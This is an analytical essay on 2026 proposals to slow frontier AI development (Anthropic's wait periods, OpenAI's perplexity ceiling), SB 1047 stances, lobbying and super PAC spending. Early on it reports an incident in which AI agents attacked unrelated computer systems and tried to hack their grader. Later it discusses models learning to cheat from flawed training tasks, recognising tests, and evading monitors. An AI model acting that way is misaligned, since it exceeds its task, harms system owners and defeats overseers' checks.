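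Musk's support for Amodei in September is also weak evidence of whether xAI is committed or opportunistic. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. But posting "Dario is right" required no sacrifice from Musk, and the leader of either kind of company might have done it. Holding back the next version of Grok until an outside evaluator had tested it for dangerous abilities would be much harder for an opportunistic company to imitate.

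## Limits on the pace of AI development: the proposals of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Under the proposal, which Amodei called pacing, companies would take enough time over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Musk endorsed the essay with the words "Dario is right." In November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Unlike most recent requests from Anthropic and OpenAI, both proposals would restrict models inside the laboratory as well as those on sale.

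### AI that builds AI

The two companies describe the same scenario of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI takes less time to develop than the one before. The people who test and monitor models can't speed up as much. Eventually a company relies on a model that nobody understands to build a stronger one, and if that model has aims its developers did not intend, nobody can notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI able to fully build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

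Amodei wrote in September that this process had started across the industry and had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring its work.

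The incident injured nobody and did very little economic damage. Amodei's forecast of a botnet within six to twelve months assumes that a later swarm will be more capable and similarly misaligned. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Developers will train their models against the behaviour they saw, and those models may stop misbehaving or only learn not to get caught.

Amodei thinks the six-month pause that Musk and others called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not deceive or scheme to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe the dangerous behaviour directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

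His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

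Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and had begun working with some by the end of November, but the rest of the plan depends on people Amodei doesn't control.

### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he added that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states.

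Much of this extends Anthropic's framework of June 2026. The speed limit is new, and would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

Such a wait would have little effect while AI research is slow, but a large effect if it becomes very fast. The table shows the time between models, using invented figures for how long a developer needs to build the next model with help from its newest one.

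| Time needed with the newest model's help | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| 20 days | 34 days | 80 days | 110 days |

A 90-day wait makes the slowest of these cycles 1.5 times as long and the fastest 5.5 times as long. This suits the scenario because the rule is strictest when people have the least time to keep up. The table somewhat overstates the effect, since developers could continue their research with the previous model during the wait.

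Legislators would also have to define what counts as a new model. A developer that improved the same system a little every week could claim that it never made a new one, and a self-improving AI might well develop that way. The rule would therefore need to count accumulated improvement, which requires a measure of capability.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Parekh reports that this policy is already in effect. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

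The wait is probably better designed than the training delay because it lets safety researchers study the new model before anyone relies on it. If training is delayed, they have only older models to study, although they can still improve the methods and security that the new model will need.

### Perplexity as a ceiling

OpenAI's proposal would base limits on a model's capability rather than on waiting periods. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

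A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate perplexity. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that each word is one token and that a model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the model's log-perplexity, also called its loss. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

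A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that last model, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the correct token would typically get a probability of about 50%.

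There is good reason to think that loss tracks something important, because predicting the next line of an unfamiliar program requires working out what the program is for. Pachocki argues that most other AI techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Loss is also a better measure than compute, which the state laws use for their thresholds, because loss falls when a company finds a better algorithm, even if the company uses no more chips.

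Nobody knows how to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear next and that companies may not be testing for them. A company can't write a specific test for a danger it hasn't thought of, so this uncertainty is his best argument for a ceiling, though it is also a weakness in the measure.

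### Ways around the ceiling

Loss measures only the results of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal but thought loss had three drawbacks as a limit.

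One drawback of a ceiling on loss is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports figures from Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a ceiling set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

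In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a ceiling. He modelled the scores of 19 reasoning models on a general capability index as a function of their loss and release date. The models had downloadable weights and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress was independent of loss. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year at the ceiling would still bring about six months' progress. The true figure could be higher, because companies would move researchers and chips to whatever the ceiling didn't cover.

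That is what Kaplan fears most. Faulty reinforcement learning tasks can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, found evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Capping only pretraining might therefore increase the misalignment that OpenAI wants to guard against.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z, yet the model could be brilliant. A developer could also use a subtler trick. Suppose one word makes up 1% of the test text, and the developer trains its model to give that word a probability of one in a million instead of one half. The average loss would rise by 0.13, so a model with a loss of 0.70 would measure 0.83. After the measurement, the developer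 could retrain the model to predict the word normally.

Honest companies would have trouble comparing their results too. If another company's software split "really like chocolate" into six tokens instead of three, a model that gave those words the same overall probability would have a loss of 0.69 instead of 1.39. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any ceiling. OpenAI employees answered that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, because companies can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The test text is a harder problem, because each company currently measures loss on its own private code. An independent body could hold a secret test text for everyone, but companies would have to let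 it examine their models before training was finished.

Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure and add three others: the overall ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the scenario that worries both companies, but it is also the hardest to measure, and a company's own researchers would supply most of the evidence.

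### What OpenAI left open

Pachocki did not propose a number for the first ceiling, though his expectations suggest one just above 0.70. There is not much time to agree on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

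He did not name anyone to enforce the ceiling either. He suggested lifting it once there is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions and which he expects to become less reliable. This milestone addresses a sensible subject, but somebody has to decide whether a new monitor is good enough, and every company at the ceiling would want the answer to be yes. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is safe. A company that took the milestone seriously might therefore have to wait for years.

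Stein-Perlman also objects that a ceiling on models lets research continue. Scientists at a company held below the ceiling would keep finding better methods, and models' abilities could jump when the ceiling lifted or if a thief took the methods to a country without one. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on such jumps being rare. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computing power that companies use, or delay the deployment of new models. Amodei's speed limit resembles the second option.

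Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made the idea a company position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, according to Downes (2026). They mentioned perplexity as a measure of progress, but it doesn't suit a limit relative to people, because language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token.

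Downes calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each company decides for itself when a limit may change, but too harsh if someone independent decides, and OpenAI has not said which it wants.

The company has made one sacrifice of its own. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outsider who had verified the pause. The pause came a month after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, when even an opportunistic company would have had reason to stop and check its systems.

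### Does the case for pacing hold?

Anthropic and OpenAI need six things to be true:

1. AI is speeding up AI research and will soon speed it up much more.
2. Safety work will fall behind unless capabilities grow more slowly.
3. Companies will use the extra time to make their models safer.
4. No company can gain that time by slowing down alone.
5. Outsiders can tell whether a company is keeping to the limit.
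6. Less careful developers will not overtake the ones that slow down.

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is strong but incomplete. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. But more code doesn't mean proportionately more discoveries. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss is stronger evidence, though larger training runs could also have caused some of it, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how the loss was measured. In October Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its own research. On this evidence, a government could reasonably prepare for AI to accelerate its own development, even without being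 sure that this has begun everywhere.

It is less certain that safety work will fall behind, because AI can help with safety research too. If it sped up both kinds of work equally, the gap between them need not grow. But some safeguards depend on people, such as regulators reading reports, boards meeting, and someone deciding whether to trust an AI's results about itself. Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This expected decline is a stronger reason to slow down than a shortage of researchers.

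Neither a wait nor a ceiling makes a company spend the time on safety. During a 90-day wait, a company could assign its best staff to the next product. Embedded evaluators would see this, and a law could require them to report what the company did with the time. Without that requirement, Amodei's extra year or two might only delay the problem.

A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have done, but this gains little time for everyone else. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's training delay, which lasts at least 42 days, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's in-house institute had made a similar point in June, writing that without a coordinated global slowdown "we are left with the current situation", in which many developers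 build powerful technology at breakneck speed (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The estimate counts only the direct effect. Amodei hopes good practices will spread because job candidates and customers reward them, a process he calls the race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. This process may well work for publishing a safety report or admitting evaluators, which require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a training delay, because a competitor gains by not copying it.

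A wait is easier to verify than a ceiling. An evaluator inside the company can check which model the researchers are using, whereas a determined company could manipulate a loss figure through its choices about tokens, text and training. But only Anthropic has described giving evaluators this kind of access in response to the September essay, and a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

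China is the hardest part of the case. Amodei estimated that in early 2025 DeepSeek trailed American companies by seven to ten months. Two 90-day waits would use up most of that lead, so his plan depends on chip controls to lengthen it. In November he praised the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which is useful after something goes wrong but doesn't slow development. If the controls fail, American companies could follow a speed limit for only a few generations of models before a Chinese laboratory caught up.

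A modest wait does better on these tests than a ceiling on loss. It delays development by weeks rather than years, and it becomes stronger as the danger grows. The case for it still depends on a law that binds every leading American developer, because a voluntary wait achieves so little.

### Who sets the pace

Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a leading AI company should not set the pace for everyone. An equal slowdown for all companies would tend to preserve their current positions, which suits the leader. Amodei partly concedes the problem, writing that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz sees this as two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards standards he considers woefully inadequate, and thinks it is a bad trade-off.

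Amodei could reply that he is asking Congress to set the pace. That is a good answer if legislators write the rules themselves, but a weaker one if they copy his proposals. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

The commercial effect also depends on the type of limit. A fixed ceiling, like the growth cap that OpenAI suggested in 2023, hurts the leader most. A compulsory wait delays every company by the same number of days, which is better for the leader. Anthropic's preference for the wait is therefore slightly suspicious, but Kaplan's objections to the ceiling are sound regardless of who benefits.

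Limits agreed between competitors also face the same antitrust problem as Hassabis's plan, and a good motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding was illegal, rejecting the society's argument that such bidding would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

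Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That is legally safer than a contract, though a court might still infer an agreement if the companies had negotiated the limits together. Congress could remove most of the doubt by imposing the limits itself, or by exempting safety agreements that a federal agency supervises. The exemption would need to be narrow, or companies could use it to agree on many other things.

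### The White House accord

So far, the government itself has contributed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord concerns AI in general, since the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". It is voluntary and relies on a company's internal controls, an internal safety team, outside auditors and scrutiny by the board of directors. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

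Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards for their checks are settled.

These arrangements could expose a company that ignores its own safety rules. They set no ceiling on capability and no minimum time between models, so a company could satisfy its auditors while improving its models as fast as it liked. A company that broke its promises would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty under the accord. None of the six developers is Chinese.

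Altman has suggested using the accord to do more. The signatories promised to establish standards and best practices, and he believes discussing perplexity could further those goals. A compulsory wait would be easier to add to the January standards, because Anthropic already observes a short one and an auditor could check compliance without seeing any private code.

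## What the companies did on the same bill, and what they spent

Companies risk more by taking a side on a bill that may become law than by signing a voluntary accord. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk took sides on California's SB 1047. The differences between their positions are unusually informative because they were judging the same bill and knew similarly little about how fast AI would improve.

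### SB 1047

That July's version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to oversee developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol before anyone was harmed.

Anthropic did not support that version. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its amendments, and said it might or might not do so if they made only some. Its main requests were to:

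- abolish the Frontier Model Division and let developers decide what their protocols contain
- allow lawsuits before a catastrophe only over missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks
- remove rules on cloud companies' customer checks and on uniform pricing
- narrow the protection for whistleblowers
- give developers 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours
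- exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives from the bill's "critical harms"

Anthropic wanted the bill to drop most enforcement before a catastrophe and rely on deterrence instead. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a flaw in its safety protocol had contributed to it, even if someone else had committed the crime. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, and that a state agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong ones. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and staff had found many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product launch.

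That is a good argument against detailed rules, but deterrence works poorly against catastrophes because a developer can't lose more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $20 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the whole risk.

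Anthropic's letter recommends deterrence partly because it should appeal to "honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But most of the harm would fall on other people. A year earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate for a government ban on releasing models that failed safety tests, which suits his threat model much better.

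However, a company that cared only about profit would be very unlikely to volunteer to share liability for its customers' crimes. Google and OpenAI asked the White House for protection from liability the following March.

On 15 August an Assembly committee passed the bill with amendments that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed partly in response to Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments removed the new division and limited enforcement before harm occurs. Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Amodei, who signed the letter, was not certain. He still worried about how the state would direct auditors and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm. He expected serious misuse in perhaps as little as one to three years, and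 did not think Congress would act in time.

OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of safe development but wanted federal rules instead. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies understand chemical, biological and nuclear dangers best, that states would compete with them for scarce experts, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

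The two letters rest on opposite forecasts about whether Congress would soon pass a national standard, and Amodei's was right. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed one. OpenAI had little reason to expect one soon, because much of the federal policy Kwon cited was voluntary or still in draft, and the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal the executive order he praised.

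Given the scenario OpenAI described in 2023, one would expect it to support SB 1047 at least conditionally, since the bill was much milder than the licences Altman had requested 15 months earlier. Kwon suggested no amendments, and Wiener replied that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The argument about scarce experts deserves an answer, but it was weaker by then because legislators had already replaced the new division with a board inside an existing agency.

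Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework in May, and Anthropic described the bill's protocols as broadly similar to that framework in its July letter. Given Google DeepMind's threat model, one would therefore have expected Google to support the core of the bill and perhaps propose many amendments.

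Musk supported the bill in a post on X on 26 August. He said the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate other products that may endanger the public. His fear of extinction and his rivalry with OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, both predict this position. The bill would also have applied to xAI, but xAI was a newcomer with fewer products for it to disrupt.

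Opposition to SB 1047 doesn't prove that a company put profit first. Several Democratic members of Congress and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, also opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Better evidence of the companies' motives is that Anthropic listed changes that would win its support, while OpenAI did not.

### Lobbying

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both set records in the first quarter of 2026, and both spent more in the second. The table combines first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, with second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

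| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| X | $190,000 | $190,000 |

The figures for X leave out SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Alphabet's figures cover all its lobbying, from search to YouTube, so they don't show that it cares more about AI policy than Anthropic does.

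Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a watchdog group. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in the first nine months of 2026. POGO seems to count more broadly than Issue One, since its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.

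These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic took in an average of $1.97 million about every 23 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The lobbying totals in disclosures also don't show what the lobbyists asked for, including whether they wanted stricter rules or opposed them.

### Super PACs

Election money is easier to interpret because the groups that spend it state their aims and name their opponents. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the spending on congressional races came from two rival networks.

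Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a national law that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, counted $25 million from Brockman. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he gave his own money, not the company's.

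Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The company gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. A second gift in July brought the total to $40 million (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic said it made the first gift because the group opposes federal attempts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026), which matches the company's own position on preemption. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

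Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's donations on elections. That restriction matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other advocacy and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. It does not have to name those donors.

Google has put company money into state politics. Super PACs that Google and Meta support spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

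The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-written the RAISE Act. Stan puts Public First's spending in his favour at about $15 million, while a report reprinted by Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, puts it at roughly $12 million. With other groups included, spending for Bores totalled about $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

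Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost to Micah Lasher, but the group did not gain an obvious ally. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he told both AI companies that he would not take direction from them.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had named the RAISE Act as a template for federal law. Meanwhile, a super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was spending millions to keep one of the Act's authors out of Congress. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that the two positions are consistent if the concern is which state rules survive. That is plausible, since the Act had become much milder by the time OpenAI praised it. But Brockman's donation is evidence of his own aims, which OpenAI's other leaders may not share.

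AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count that Stan cites. Their victories are weak evidence of their influence. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but many were likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same problem with the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

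After the New York primary, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and defeated her on 3 November. Most Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which network backed them. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

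Anthropic's $40 million gift is a firmer commitment than an essay and is much larger than its lobbying budget. But it equals about eight hours of the company's revenue, and a company that expected stricter rules to hurt its competitors could have given the same amount.

### Research on influence

The amount a company spends on influencing policy does not measure how much influence it has. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for their 2024 study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. They asked what a captured policy would look like, which companies were shaping policy, and how. Fifteen interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information.

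The experts worried mostly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Sacks accuses Anthropic of nearly the reverse, using strict rules to hold back competitors. An extinction warning could still fit the experts' description if it drew officials' attention away from harms AI is already causing.

The study shows what informed people believed about companies' influence, but it can't establish how much influence any company had. Seventeen interviews are too few to draw conclusions from small differences between the counts, and the experts spoke before either super PAC network existed. Campaign Legal Center's newer case study documents more of the money. However, the Center wants to change campaign finance law, and it mostly infers influence from gifts that preceded favourable policies, which an administration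 might have adopted anyway.

Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who has often fought the company, agrees that OpenAI weakened both laws. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Lobbyists and their critics both have reasons to exaggerate lobbyists' influence, which makes their agreement less conclusive.

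A more reliable method is to compare a company's written requests with successive drafts of a bill. The clearest case here by that measure is Anthropic's effect on SB 1047, and most of the changes it won weakened the bill. That fits the pattern the experts feared. The changes didn't necessarily harm the public, though, because a poorly designed bill can be worse than a modest one.

### Positions that cost money

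Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best example of a costly position. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, although its contract was worth up to $200 million. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a military supply chain risk. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, with limits it described as similar to Anthropic's.

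The contract was worth less than 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of October 2025. The label put more revenue at risk, because military contractors might also have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic's stand may have attracted some customers and recruits, but the company could not have counted on them to make up the loss.

Amodei's fear of AI-powered repression predicts the restriction on surveillance well. The restriction on weapons fits a fear of mistakes, because an unreliable model could kill the wrong people. Neither restriction has much to do with extinction. Anthropic was not hostile to the armed forces. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, it had argued that the federal government, not California, should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions when the federal government made that decision.

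This is stronger evidence of commitment than Anthropic's support for transparency laws, which mostly formalised what the company already did. It shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but not necessarily its place at the frontier.

### Positions that coincide with gain

Large companies often recommend rules that exempt smaller firms. The exemption does them little harm, because many startups are their customers, and it removes a sympathetic group of opponents. In its September 2026 requests, OpenAI did not specify where Congress should set the threshold for exemption.

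A stock market listing gives a company reasons to talk about danger and reasons to avoid the subject. A company that warns its product may soon be able to take over the internet is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Karpf thinks Amodei puts ambition ahead of concern, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". While preparing the listing, Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. But a company that believes careful developers must stay at the frontier also needs money for chips, so either ambition or concern could explain the listing.

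Anthropic's actions after the sale are more useful evidence. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced a six-week delay to its next training run. A delay has less promotional value than a warning, and the new shareholders bear part of the cost. The evidence is still modest, because the delay was short and Anthropic had already raised its money.

OpenAI made its September request eight weeks before an election, at a time when AI had become unpopular. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. A company in that position gains from asking for regulation even if Congress ignores the request.

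### Which explanation fits

For each position, the table gives a judgement of whether an observer would have expected it from the company's stated scenario, its commercial interest, both or neither. The third column gives a rating of the evidence for that judgement.

| Position | Predicted by | Evidence | Most telling detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: licensing and an inspectorate, 2023 | Both | Weak | It proposed no number, date or draft law |
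| OpenAI: opposition to SB 1047, 2024 | Commercial interest | Moderate | It suggested no amendments |
| OpenAI: voluntary testing and preemption, 2025 | Both | Moderate | The scenario was Chinese dominance, not loss of control |
| OpenAI: mandatory federal rules, 2026 | Both | Moderate | It backed outside audits but not a veto on releases |
| Google: opposition to SB 1047, then preemption, 2024–25 | Commercial interest | Moderate | Its requests hardly mention its laboratory's main fears |
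| Hassabis: a standards body, 2026 | Both | Weak | Google has not asked Congress for it |
| Anthropic: amendments to SB 1047, 2024 | Both | Moderate | It wanted less enforcement but accepted liability |
| Anthropic: independent testing and power to block models, 2026 | Scenario | Moderate | The power would threaten its own best products |
| Anthropic: chip export controls, 2025–26 | Both | Moderate | OpenAI had the same interest but did not break with its trade group |
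| Anthropic: limits on military use, 2026 | Scenario | Fairly strong | It lost government business |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: limits on pace, 2026 | Both | Weak | Each has slowed down only briefly by itself |
| Musk: support for SB 1047, 2024 | Both | Weak | The bill would have bound xAI and OpenAI |
| xAI: removal of its honesty limit, by June 2026 | Neither | Moderate | Musk's theory depends on honesty |

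Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is hard to interpret because the evidence about its motives is mixed. It asked for less enforcement before a catastrophe, which would have made compliance easier, and its threat model gives little reason to wait until people have died. But it accepted liability that its competitors later tried to avoid, and it told Newsom the bill was probably worth having even though it had won only about half of what it wanted. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have used the rejected amendments as an excuse to oppose the bill. Anthropic most likely wanted a law and as much freedom as possible under it.

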